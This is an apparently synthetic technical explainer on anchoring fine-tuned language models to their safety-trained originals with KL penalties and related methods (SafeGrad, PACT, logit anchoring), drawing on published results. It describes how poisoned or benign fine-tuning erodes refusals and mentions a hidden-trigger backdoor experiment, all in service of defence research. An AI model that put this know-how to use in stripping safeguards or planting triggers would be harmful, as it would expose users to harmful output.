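# Choosing anchor prompts for safety-preserving fine-tuning

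## What it means to anchor a fine-tuned model to the original

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to prepare it for one job such as sorting customer reviews or solving school mathematics problems. Most models that companies offer to the public have had safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Fine-tuning can undo part of this training. One remedy is to add a penalty whenever the model being trained behaves differently from the original. Nobody can compute this penalty over every possible input, so whoever runs the training has to choose a finite set of prompts for it, called anchor prompts.

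### Fine-tuning through a provider

Many customers who want a tailored model never receive its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the usual arrangement, described in OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of at least ten prompts with the desired answers, and the company trains its model on the file and hosts the result for the customer to query. The company is the fine-tuning provider, and the uploaded prompts and answers are the task data. OpenAI is phasing out this service. Its *Deprecations* page says that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and that active customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Fine-tuning is still available elsewhere. For example, Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, put its first model, Inkling, on its own fine-tuning service in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's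 Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

The provider runs the training, so it can change the training objective. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *SafeGrad* that the provider may also face legal liability if its hosted model produces harmful content, whatever the customer uploaded.

Some customers upload poisoned data, which is task data with harmful examples mixed in. Yi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 examples of a sentiment-classification task, 5% of them harmful. They then gave the model 1,000 harmful test requests and used a second model, Llama Guard 3, to classify the answers. Without any defence, the harmful score, which is the percentage of answers classified as unsafe, was 34.9%. It rose to 53.8% when a quarter of the training examples were harmful. Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed near 94% throughout, so a provider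 who tested only the task would not have noticed the problem.

Fine-tuning on benign data, which contains no harmful examples, can also weaken refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that the model answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. OpenAI tells customers in its guide to expect improvements from 50 to 100 examples, so 100 is an ordinary amount of data.

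The damage depends heavily on the training method. The 75.4% comes from full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Under LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, the same number of examples gave 2.4%, which is below the starting point. With 5,000 examples, however, LoRA reached 44.8%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial safety losses from LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though smaller ones than harmful data caused. Scores from different papers are not strictly comparable, because the test requests and classifiers differ. Still, the range is wide enough to show that benign fine-tuning sometimes does almost no damage and sometimes does severe damage, and that a provider cannot tell which will happen by checking the customer's file for harmful content.

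### The objective

An anchored training run minimises a sum of two terms:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + β × (average over anchor prompts of the KL divergence between the reference model and the tuned model)

Here θ denotes the weights being trained. The task loss L_task is the usual cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the customer's answers. The reference model is a frozen copy of the safety-trained model from before fine-tuning. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero only when the two are equal. The anchor set is the finite collection of anchor prompts used in the run.

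The weight β sets how strongly training favours staying close to the reference model over learning the task. When β is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary fine-tuning. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about three billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems and measured a range of behaviours, including refusal, truthfulness and flattery of the user. Without a penalty, the measures moved by 4.68 percentage points on average. With β at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50, the average shift fell to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 points. The penalty depends only on distance from the reference model, so it reduced improvements as well as damage.

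An anchor prompt needs no hand-written answer, because the reference model's probabilities are the target. *Two to Tango* (2026), which presents a method for selecting training examples, uses this KL term when safe written answers are unavailable. It also points out that the two models are identical at the start of training, so the gradient of the term is exactly zero. An anchor therefore has no effect until training on the task data has changed the model.

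Anchoring takes extra computation, since both the original and the fine-tuned model have to process every anchor. With LoRA the overhead is fairly small. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) explain in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that switching off the LoRA add-on gives back the original model, so a second copy doesn't have to be kept in memory.

### Two directions, and the text in between

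KL divergence is not symmetric. For next-token probabilities p_ref and p_tuned, with the sum running over all possible tokens z and natural logarithms throughout,

KL(reference, tuned) = Σ p_ref(z) × log [p_ref(z) / p_tuned(z)]

KL(tuned, reference) = Σ p_tuned(z) × log [p_tuned(z) / p_ref(z)]

The literature usually calls KL(reference, tuned) forward KL and KL(tuned, reference) reverse KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how they penalize different mistakes in a student model that learns from a teacher, and the same account holds with the tuned model as student and the reference model as teacher. Forward KL grows when the tuned model gives low probability to a token that the reference model finds likely, so it pushes the tuned model to cover everything the reference model might have written. Reverse KL grows when the tuned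 model favours a token that the reference model finds unlikely, but changes little when the tuned model drops likely tokens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes the two by which model supplies the samples, which is the reference model in forward KL and the tuned model in reverse KL.

Yi and colleagues penalise KL(reference, tuned), while Elcock and colleagues penalise KL(tuned, reference). The choice of direction hardly matters while the models stay close, since the two quantities are nearly equal when the changes are small. It matters once a refusal has begun to weaken, as the worked example below illustrates.

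A language model writes one token at a time, and each token's distribution depends on all the text before it. A prompt alone therefore fixes only the distribution of the first token, so comparing the tuned model with the reference model beyond that token requires an answer text. An anchor is a prompt plus this answer text, and the penalty sums or averages the divergence between the two models at each position in the answer. Kaczér and colleagues compute their penalty on the training data, so the answers are the customer's own. The reference model or the tuned model can also write the answers.

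The source of the answers affects what a KL penalty measures. If the answers are sampled from the reference model, the sum of KL(reference, tuned) over positions equals, on average, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. The same holds for KL(tuned, reference) only if the answers are sampled from the tuned model, and because that model changes throughout training, they soon stop being samples from its current version. Text from another source can still be used for the penalty, but the two models are then compared only in the contexts that occur in that text.

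Some token positions carry more information about safety than others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmful examples and compared it with the original at each token of its answers to harmful requests. The change was far larger over the first few tokens than later, so they proposed a constraint concentrated on those tokens. Guo and colleagues' later experiments on Llama 3.1 are partly consistent with this result. In a version that had received 10,000 additional safety examples before benign fine-tuning, starting each answer with an apology, without changing the weights, cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a version with only 256 such examples, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words did not fully account for that version's unsafe answers.

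Averaging the divergence over token positions can make the penalty tiny even when the anchor contains the right prompt. Suppose the two models differ sharply in how likely they are to begin with a refusal, but continue a refusal in the same way. Over a 100-token refusal, a divergence of 0.96 at the first token averages out to about 0.01 per position.

### Training on the original model's own answers

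Some methods never compute a KL divergence. They interleave extra examples with the task data, and let the original model write the answers to them. This turns out to be closely related to the penalty above. Take a prompt x and answers y drawn from the reference model. The average cross-entropy loss of the tuned model on those answers is

−Σ p_ref(y|x) × log p_tuned(y|x)

with the sum now over whole answers. Adding and subtracting Σ p_ref(y|x) × log p_ref(y|x) splits it in two:

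KL(reference, tuned) − Σ p_ref(y|x) × log p_ref(y|x)

The second part is the entropy of the reference model, a measure of how varied its answers are. It does not depend on the tuned model's weights, so training cannot change it. Lowering the cross-entropy on the reference model's answers therefore lowers KL(reference, tuned) by the same amount. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) states the identity for any target distribution; here the target is the reference model.

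The share of interleaved examples then acts as β. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) defines its objective as the task loss plus λ times the cross-entropy on answers from the original model, where λ = r/(1 − r) and r is the fraction of examples in the mix that use those answers. If one tenth of the examples are self-generated, λ is one ninth.

The equality holds on average over many samples, and only if nobody has altered or selected the answers. A single sampled answer raises the probability of one continuation, whereas distribution matching gives the tuned model a target for every possible next token at once. Yi and colleagues prefer the KL loss for this reason. A standard refusal written by a person is even further from the reference model's distribution, since it need not resemble anything that model would have written. In practice, methods also edit their data. For example, Fang and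 colleagues rewrite the original model's unsafe answers into refusals before training on them, which is sensible for safety but moves the target away from the reference model.

Selecting among a model's answers can matter as much as rewriting them. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the models' own correct answers to a task and found clear losses on other tasks, including safety tests. Training on answers the model wrote itself therefore does not guarantee preservation. The result is consistent with the identity, because keeping only correct answers changes the target distribution, and all the prompts came from the new task.

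### A two-prompt example

Suppose a model has only two options for its first token on each prompt. On a task prompt, both options begin a useful answer. On a harmful request, one begins a refusal and the other begins a compliant answer. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities as follows.

| Prompt | Reference model | Tuned model | KL(reference, tuned) | KL(tuned, reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
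| Harmful request (refuse, comply) | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.50 |

The entry of 0.96 is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.70), or 1.095 − 0.132. The sampling identity gives the same value for this row, since the cross-entropy of 1.16 minus the reference model's entropy of 0.20 is 0.96.

Now let β be 0.5 and use KL(reference, tuned). With the task prompt as the only anchor, the penalty for the whole change is 0.0004. If the customer wants the first option, raising its probability from 0.60 to 0.62 lowers the task loss by 0.033. That is far more than the penalty, so the change lowers the total loss, although the model now complies with the harmful request more often than not. With both prompts in the anchor set, the average divergence is 0.48 and the penalty is 0.24. The penalty now exceeds the reduction in task loss, so the model has to learn the task without weakening the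 refusal.

The direction of KL makes a modest difference in the table and a larger one when the original model's probability of refusing is closer to 1. If the reference model had refused with probability 0.999 and the tuned model with 0.30, KL(reference, tuned) would be 1.20 and KL(tuned, reference) would be 4.22. KL(tuned, reference) keeps growing as the original model's chance of complying approaches zero. Neither direction helps with a harmful request if the penalty isn't computed on it.

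The example leaves out a possible benefit of task-data anchors. It treats the model's answers to the two prompts as if they could change independently, but in a real network the same weights produce both, so keeping the answer to one prompt from changing may also preserve the answers to others. This preservation on prompts outside the anchor set is called carry-over. It can be bounded mathematically under certain assumptions, but how much occurs in a given model mostly has to be measured by experiment.

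Researchers have drawn anchor prompts from the user's task data, curated sets of harmful requests, a single harmful request, general harmless instructions, and prompts that the model writes itself, sometimes in the format of the user's data. Which of these belong in the anchor set, how far does the protection extend to requests outside it, and what data must a provider have before the first customer's file arrives?

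## Anchoring on the user's own task data

The customer's file is the source of anchor prompts that takes the least extra work to use. The training run already has to process its prompts and answers, so the provider needs only the reference model in addition. It is uncertain how far the protection reaches. A file of chat summaries or mathematics problems contains no harmful requests, so a penalty computed on it can preserve refusals only if its effect carries over to such requests.

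### Slowing change in the first few tokens

The constraint on opening tokens that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 uses only the task data. It has no separate penalty term. Instead, it replaces the cross-entropy loss at each token t of the customer's answer with

loss_t = (2/β_t) × log(1 + exp(β_t × Δ_t))

Δ_t = log p_ref(y_t) − log p_tuned(y_t)

Here y_t is the token in the customer's answer, and both models receive the prompt and the answer up to that point. Δ_t starts at zero because the two models start out identical, and it becomes negative as training makes the token more likely than under the reference model. The constant β_t sets how soon the loss levels off. When β_t is close to zero, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus a constant. When β_t is very large, the loss approaches 2 × max(Δ_t, 0), which is zero once the tuned model gives the token at least as much probability as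 the reference model does. Raising the probability further then doesn't reduce the loss.

The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight of 2σ(β_t × Δ_t), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If Δ_t is −2, training has made the token about 7.4 times as likely as before. With β_t = 2, the weight is then 2σ(−4), or about 0.04, which nearly stops training on that token. With β_t = 0.1, the weight is 2σ(−0.2), or about 0.90, and training continues almost as usual. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five, and 0.1 for all later tokens.

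The same weight equals 2/(1 + r^β), where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. As a token's probability rises, the weight therefore falls fastest for tokens that were very unlikely under the reference model. If the second token of a harmful answer starts at a probability of 0.001, the weight has dropped to 0.1 by the time training raises that probability to 0.0044, which is still very low. The second token of an ordinary task answer that starts at 0.2 reaches about 0.87 before the weight falls that far. This is how one rule can block harmful answers and still let the model learn a task, without labels for which examples are harmful. It also suggests that the model will learn a harmless task less well if the answers begin with tokens that were very unlikely under the reference model.

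The objective differs from a KL penalty in two ways. It depends only on the probability of the customer's token, not on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other tokens. And since the weight is never negative, the loss only slows the tuned model's departure from the reference model and never pushes it back.

Tightly constraining every token can hurt task performance. When Qi and colleagues set β to 2 for every token, Llama 2 7B Chat was very safe, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model had scored 25.5% before any fine-tuning, so a strong setting of this loss evidently does not leave it unchanged. Kaczér and colleagues, who used a plain KL penalty against emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after training on narrow bad examples), also found worse performance on tasks unlike the original model's usual output.

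### Results on poisoned data

Qi and colleagues tested the objective on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 1.1 7B with 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmful score is the percentage that received a 5. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's score from 1.5% to 88.9%, but with the constraint it rose only to 4.6%. Gemma's score started at 1.8% and rose to 81.6% without the constraint and 1.9% with it. The constraint also worked fairly well against a hidden trigger, where the model learns to comply only if a request contains a secret phrase. Llama's harmful score on requests with the phrase was 90.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.9% with the constraint.

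Newer models have been harder to protect this way. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied the constraint to four of them, using 5,000 training examples, of which 500 were harmful. It scored the results on several public sets of harmful requests, including HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the classifier. For Qwen2.5 7B trained on mathematics data, the HarmBench score was 94.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and still 80.0% with the constraint. The constrained model also failed to learn the task, with an accuracy of 55.95%, about the same as before training, compared with 81.65% after ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint did better on sentiment and news classification, cutting the HarmBench score from 95.0% to 45.5% on each. On Llama 3.1 8B with mathematics data, the score fell only from 87.0% to 78.5%. Some of the difference from Qi and colleagues' results may come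 from the set-up, because Wang and colleagues were comparing the constraint with their own method and trained with LoRA on batches of two examples, whereas Qi and colleagues used batches of 64. Still, the 2024 scores seem an unreliable guide to how well the constraint works on later models.

### Restricting the penalty to refusal words

Wang and colleagues' own method, PACT, also computes a KL penalty on the task data, but applies it to only 50 tokens of the vocabulary. Their reason is that a weak penalty on the whole vocabulary lets refusals erode, while a strong one prevents the model from learning the task.

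To find the 50 tokens, they had the safety-trained Qwen2.5 7B answer harmful questions from WildJailbreak, a public collection. They then ran that model and its base version, from before instruction and safety training, over the same answers. At every position, they recorded how much more probability the safety-trained model gave to each token in the vocabulary than the base model did. A token's score is the average of these differences, and the 50 highest scorers are the safety tokens. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and "assistant", which are everyday words that are frequent in refusals. The calculation does not use the customer's file, and a provider could do it once per model. But it requires harmful questions and access to the base model, so PACT does not run entirely on task data.

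Wang and colleagues tested the list by changing token scores as the base model generated answers. With the scores unchanged, 33.5% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Boosting the 50 safety tokens cut this to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. Banning the safety tokens raised the unsafe rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%. They conclude that safety depends strongly on these tokens. The boosting result shows that the tokens are enough to produce a refusal. The small effect of the ban is weaker evidence that refusals need them, and the model tested had no safety training.

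The penalty first reweights the reference model's probabilities by the token scores w(v):

q_ref(v) = p_ref(v) × w(v) / Σ p_ref(v′) × w(v′)

with the sum running over the safety tokens. It is then the average, over positions in the answer, of KL(q_ref, q_tuned), where q_tuned is the tuned model's distribution over the same tokens without any weights. The total loss adds three times this penalty to the cross-entropy.

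Since the weights appear only on the reference side, the penalty is generally not zero when the two models give the same probabilities. Suppose the reference model divides its probability equally between two safety tokens, and one has three times the score of the other. The target is then 0.75 and 0.25, so the penalty trains the tuned model to favour the token more typical of refusals more than the reference model does. This may be why some models were safer after PACT training than before fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B's HarmBench score fell from 9.5% before fine-tuning to 0.0% after PACT training on poisoned mathematics data.

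### When the reference model's own signal is wrong

A poisoned example contains a harmful request followed by a harmful answer. To compute a penalty at the tenth token of the answer, both models are given the first nine, which already comply with the request. A safety-trained model is much less likely to refuse after such a start. When Qi and colleagues started Llama 2 7B Chat's answers with five tokens of harmful text, it went on to answer harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. At such positions, the penalty can therefore keep the fine-tuned model close to a reference model that has also stopped refusing.

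PACT corrects for this by running the reference model a second time on only the answer so far, without the prompt. Wang and colleagues rely on earlier work suggesting that a harmful context affects a model's safety signal less when the prompt is removed. They mix the two sets of predictions, giving the no-prompt version more weight when the tuned model's probability is spread widely over the safety tokens, which they interpret as a lack of confidence in refusing. The no-prompt share stays between roughly 0.27 and 0.73 over the first positions and then decays, so the correction is partly active on harmless examples too.

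The ablation added these components one at a time, using Qwen2.5 7B and news classification data, a tenth of it harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 89.9% accuracy and a HarmBench score of 95.0%.

| Penalty | Task accuracy (%) | JailbreakBench harmful score (%) | HarmBench harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the full vocabulary | 89.3 | 35.0 | 73.0 |
| Restricted to safety tokens | 88.5 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
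| With token weights added | 89.2 | 23.5 | 51.5 |
| With the no-prompt correction added | 88.7 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| With the correction decaying over the answer | 89.1 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens accounts for only 4 points of the improvement on HarmBench. The weights add another 17.5, and correcting the reference model adds 41. These results support correcting the reference model more than focusing on a few tokens, although Wang and colleagues present them as support for the latter. The table does not include a full-vocabulary KL penalty with a corrected reference model, so it does not show how much the choice of tokens matters after that correction.

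### Why poisoned data cannot show carry-over

When the anchor set is the customer's file, any harmful requests in the file are anchor prompts too. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, one anchor in ten was a harmful request, and in Qi and colleagues' run on 100 harmful examples, all of them were. Good results in these experiments show that anchoring the model on some harmful requests protects it on others, but they don't show that anchoring it on mathematics problems or news stories would protect it on harmful requests.

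Wang and colleagues plotted the penalty during training separately for task examples and harmful examples. On task examples it was small and steady, and the model learned them about as fast as it did without the penalty. On harmful examples the penalty was substantially larger and the cross-entropy loss stayed higher throughout, meaning that the model was slower to fit the harmful answers. This helps if the danger is poisoned data, because the provider doesn't have to find the bad examples first. But it also means that the protection comes mostly from harmful requests in the customer's own file, and the penalty has little to act on if the file contains none.

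One of Qi and colleagues' tests uses data that falls between poisoned and benign. Its 100 examples train the model to describe itself as an absolutely obedient agent and to begin every answer by agreeing, so they teach a persona more than answers to particular harmful requests. The harmful score was 79.5% for Llama and 83.6% for Gemma after ordinary fine-tuning, but 8.1% and 9.1% with the constraint. The constraint's effect on the persona examples seems to carry over to harmful requests, although the examples directly target the opening words of an answer, which are exactly what the constraint is designed to protect.

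### Benign data and the effect of a slow start

Task-data anchors are best tested on benign data. Qi and colleagues used three benign datasets: SAMSum (summaries of chats), SQL Create Context (turning questions into database queries) and GSM8K (mathematics). In their main comparison, Llama's harmful score after training on chat summaries was 23.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2% with the constraint. The two scores were 15.4% and 3.2% for database queries, and 3.3% and 2.0% for mathematics. The constraint reduced performance only slightly on the first two tasks but lowered accuracy on mathematics by 4.3 points. The constraint can't be properly tested on Gemma, because ordinary fine-tuning left its harmful score between 2.0% and 2.9% on all three datasets.

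Llama's scores seem to show strong carry-over. However, the constrained runs also had a learning-rate warm-up, which means that the step size rose gradually over the first ten updates, and the ordinary runs did not. Qi and colleagues separated the two in an ablation, with these harmful scores (%) for Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Training data | Ordinary | Ordinary, warm-up | Constraint | Constraint, warm-up |
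|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Obedient persona | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mostly from the constraint. This holds for the harmful examples, where warm-up alone did nothing, but not for chat summaries, where warm-up alone removed 19.6 of the 21.9 points of damage and the constraint without warm-up removed almost none. On database queries, either measure was enough. With warm-up in both arms, the constraint improved the benign scores by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 points, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. A further run also suggests that the constraint matters little for chat summaries. With β at 0.1 for every token, which is nearly ordinary cross-entropy,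 the harmful score after training on them was 3.9%.

Warm-up matters so much because the damage comes early. Training on the full set of chat summaries raised the harmful score to about 25% over more than 600 updates, but the score had already reached 22.1% after ten. For database queries, it was 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because safety and instruction training leave a model very confident in stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task answers usually begin with the answer itself. In their account, the mismatch produces very large gradients on the first tokens, and the resulting updates overshoot and disturb how the model opens all its answers, including refusals.

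If this is correct, anchoring on task data could also help preserve refusals, because limiting the change in how task answers open would also limit the change in how refusals open. But the constraint's weight is exactly 1 at the start, so the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, and a large first step can damage refusals before the constraint takes effect. A KL penalty has the same weakness, because its gradient starts at zero.

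PACT adds little evidence on benign data. Wang and colleagues ran it once on news classification without harmful examples, where ordinary fine-tuning raised the HarmBench score only from 7.0% to 8.0%. PACT brought the score to 6.0% but lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. Because ordinary fine-tuning did almost no damage to safety, the run mainly measures how much the penalty reduces accuracy when a customer's data is harmless.

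### Holding a few raw scores fixed

A simpler method has better evidence. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, chose three words common in refusals, "I", "cannot" and "can't", and penalised changes in their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At every position in the task data, the penalty is the squared difference between the original and tuned models' logits for the chosen tokens. The provider only has to pick a few words by hand, and needs no harmful requests or base model.

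Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, a benign dataset, did damage safety here. With LoRA at rank 32 (the rank sets the size of the added weights), Llama 2 7B Chat went from no harmful answers to 31.7%. Penalising changes in "I" kept the rate at 0.0%, and "cannot" gave 0.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 1.4% before fine-tuning, 14.5% after it, and 1.5% with the penalty on either word. The penalty had little effect on the training task. In a related comparison, which detected harmful compliance by matching keywords, the penalty on "I" cut the rate from 16.7% to 2.9% and raised the loss on held-out examples from 0.79 to 0.80. Each training step took about a third longer with the penalty.

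It is less clear why this works. Bach and Tran repeated the Alpaca experiment with randomly chosen tokens and found that those improved safety too, so the method can't depend entirely on choosing refusal words. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the chosen tokens stay probable. Probabilities depend on relative logits, so "I" can keep its logit and still become improbable if the logits of other tokens rise. More likely, fixing any few logits across thousands of varied prompts limits how far the model's internal state can move, which helps preserve refusals along with everything else. Bach and Tran similarly suggest that the method preserves information from the original model, but they say the mechanism remains uncertain.

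Alpaca is also an unusually favourable case because its more than 50,000 instructions span many subjects. An anchor set made from it covers much more of a model's ordinary behaviour than a customer's file on one narrow task would. Bach and Tran also trained on a narrower dataset of commonsense reasoning questions, but ordinary LoRA training left harmful compliance there at 0.19% or below, so there was no safety loss for anchoring to prevent. On 100 wholly harmful examples, the penalty on "I" cut Llama 2's harmful score from 62.3% to 0.0%, but the anchors in that test were harmful requests, as they were in PACT.

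### A plain KL penalty on narrow tasks

Elcock and colleagues studied a case closer to that of a customer with one narrow, harmless job. At its strongest setting, their full-vocabulary KL penalty on mathematics and programming data roughly halved the average shift in behaviour. The individual results are more mixed. There were 112 results, each for one measure, one model and one task, and a result counted as shifted if it had clearly moved by more than 5 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning shifted 32. A penalty weight of 0.05 was too weak to reduce this count, with 33 shifted. A weight of 0.50 left 13 shifted and another 53 too uncertain to classify. Each setting had only one training run.

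None of the measured behaviours was part of the training task, so the effect of the narrow, benign anchors carried over to other behaviours, but only partly. The totals combine refusals with truthfulness, bias, flattery and several other behaviours, so we cannot tell from them how much refusal behaviour the penalty preserved. Elcock and colleagues also measured the distance between a model's average internal activations on prompts that should trigger refusal and on prompts that should not, then divided it by the same distance in the original model. A ratio below 1 means that the model separates the two sets of prompts less sharply than before. For Qwen2.5 3B trained on mathematics, the ratio was 0.87 with a penalty weight of 0.05 and 0.92 with larger weights. Across the models they trained, the ratio correlated with changes in refusal behaviour at 0.81, so the penalty probably preserved some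 but not all refusals.

Reinforcement learning on the same tasks, where the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for correct ones, produced an average shift of 1.53 points across four models, against 4.96 for ordinary fine-tuning. The KL-penalised models did not match this. The reinforcement learning runs also had a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.005, so most of the advantage probably comes from training on the model's own answers. A provider cannot easily switch to reinforcement learning if the customer has supplied written answers but no automatic way to check new ones.

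### A cleaner test on unrelated prompts

The clearest demonstration of carry-over from task data comes from research on subliminal learning rather than refusals. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection with that trait. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, instructed a model to favour a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers or solve mathematics problems. They discarded any output that mentioned the animal and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. They then asked the copy 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and measured the probability that its answer began with that animal.

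Their remedy, liminal training, adds a penalty, KL(reference, tuned), on the task data. The penalty's weight is 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then declines steadily to zero. The anchors are all number sequences or mathematics problems, while the test questions are about other things. Averaged over five models, ordinary fine-tuning on number sequences raised the animal's probability by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for liminal training. On mathematics, the rises were 3.32 and 0.85 points. Gemma 3 4B had the largest rise from the mathematics data, 13.32 points, and liminal training reduced it only to 4.14. The average gain in mathematical accuracy was nearly the same with the penalty (22.2 points) as without it (23.0), but Llama 3 8B's gain was 7.3 points smaller with the penalty.

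The experiment shows that a penalty on one kind of prompt can stop a change that would have appeared on a completely different kind, presumably because the same updates cause both changes. But a preference for an animal is a much more minor behavior than refusal, and the probabilities involved are small. Subliminal learning also works reliably only when the data comes from a copy of the same model, and customers don't usually prepare their files that way.

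The timing of the penalty made a large difference. Applying it only during the first pass balanced learning the task and suppressing the trait better than applying it constantly, and applying it only during the last pass did worse. This fits Qi and colleagues' findings on warm-up, where most of the damage to refusals happened within ten updates. A provider that anchors on task data would therefore do well to use warm-up for the first updates, when the penalty has no effect, and apply the strongest penalty directly afterward.

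## Anchoring on a curated set of harmful requests

A provider can collect its own harmful requests instead of relying on the customer's file, check that the original model refuses them, and use them as anchors in every customer's training run. The penalty then acts directly on refusals, even when the customer's file contains only mathematics problems. Any such collection covers only a small part of what people might ask, so its value depends on how many requests it needs and how well its effect carries over to requests unlike those in it.

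### Removing the conflicting part of an update

SafeGrad, which Yi and colleagues published in 2025, combines such a collection with a change to the way training uses the customer's data. The provider holds a small trusted set of harmful requests with safe answers, 100 by default. At each step, the method draws one batch from the customer's file and another from the trusted set, on which it computes

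L_anchor = average over trusted requests x of KL(p_ref(·|x), p_tuned(·|x))

It then compares two gradients, g_task for the customer's data and g_anchor for L_anchor. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to a gradient, so if the dot product of the two is negative, a step that lowers the task loss also raises the anchor loss. In that case, SafeGrad subtracts the opposing part from the task gradient:

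g′_task = g_task − [(g_task · g_anchor) / ‖g_anchor‖²] × g_anchor

The remainder is at right angles to g_anchor. If the dot product is zero or positive, the task gradient stays the same. The update then uses g′_task + ρ × g_anchor, with ρ normally set to 1. For example, suppose a model has two weights, g_anchor is (1, 0) and g_task is (−0.3, 1). Their dot product is −0.3, so the projection changes the task gradient to (0, 1), and the combined gradient is (1, 1).

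Yi and colleagues measured the conflict between the two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, which is negative when they oppose each other. The cosine was 0.02 on benign data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. They conclude that only harmful examples cause the conflict.

Even −0.16 is a mild conflict. At that value, the projection removes a component only 16% as long as the task gradient. With ρ at 1, the anchor gradient would outweigh that component without the projection, unless the task gradient were more than six times as long as the anchor gradient. It may well be that long early in training, because the KL gradient starts at zero. The projection can act while the anchor gradient is still tiny, because it uses only the gradient's direction. It cannot act on the first update, when the anchor gradient is zero and has no direction.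 *Two to Tango* avoids the same problem by training briefly on the task alone before it uses the KL gradient.

SafeGrad's protection is approximate. It computes the projection for one batch of anchors at a time, and the AdamW optimiser then rescales the update separately for each weight, so the final update may not be at right angles to the anchor gradient.

### Results on poisoned data

Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with files of 1,000 examples of which 5% to 25% were harmful. These are the harmful scores (%) for Gemma trained on sentiment classification:

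| Harmful share of the file | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 49.36 |
| Refusals interleaved | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 22.84 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.02 |

Interleaving the trusted examples with the customer's data worked as well as SafeGrad when 5% of the file was harmful, but its protection weakened quickly as that share rose, while SafeGrad's score hardly changed. SafeGrad's score averaged 4.24% over the three models, compared with 49.31% for ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma's scores were similarly low, just under 4%, after training on news classification and mathematics.

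The method did little harm to task performance. Average accuracy on sentiment classification fell from 94.3% to 93.7%, while accuracy on mathematics rose from 60.0% to 66.2%.

### Why ten anchors can be enough

Yi and colleagues varied the number of anchors in the trusted set while keeping 10% of the file harmful. The harmful score was 4.6% with 10 anchors, 3.5% with 20, 3.7% with 50, and 3.9% with both 100 and 200. There were 1,000 test requests, so the gap between 3.5% and 3.9% is four answers. The results suggest that using more than 10 anchors made no clear difference, so 20 is not necessarily the best number.

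Cross-entropy training on safe answers needed far more examples than KL. With ten examples and the projection still in place, its harmful score was 31.5%, and it took at least 100 examples to come close to KL. In another run, whose other scores match the setting with 20% harmful data, it still did worse than KL, at 11.7% against 4.4%.

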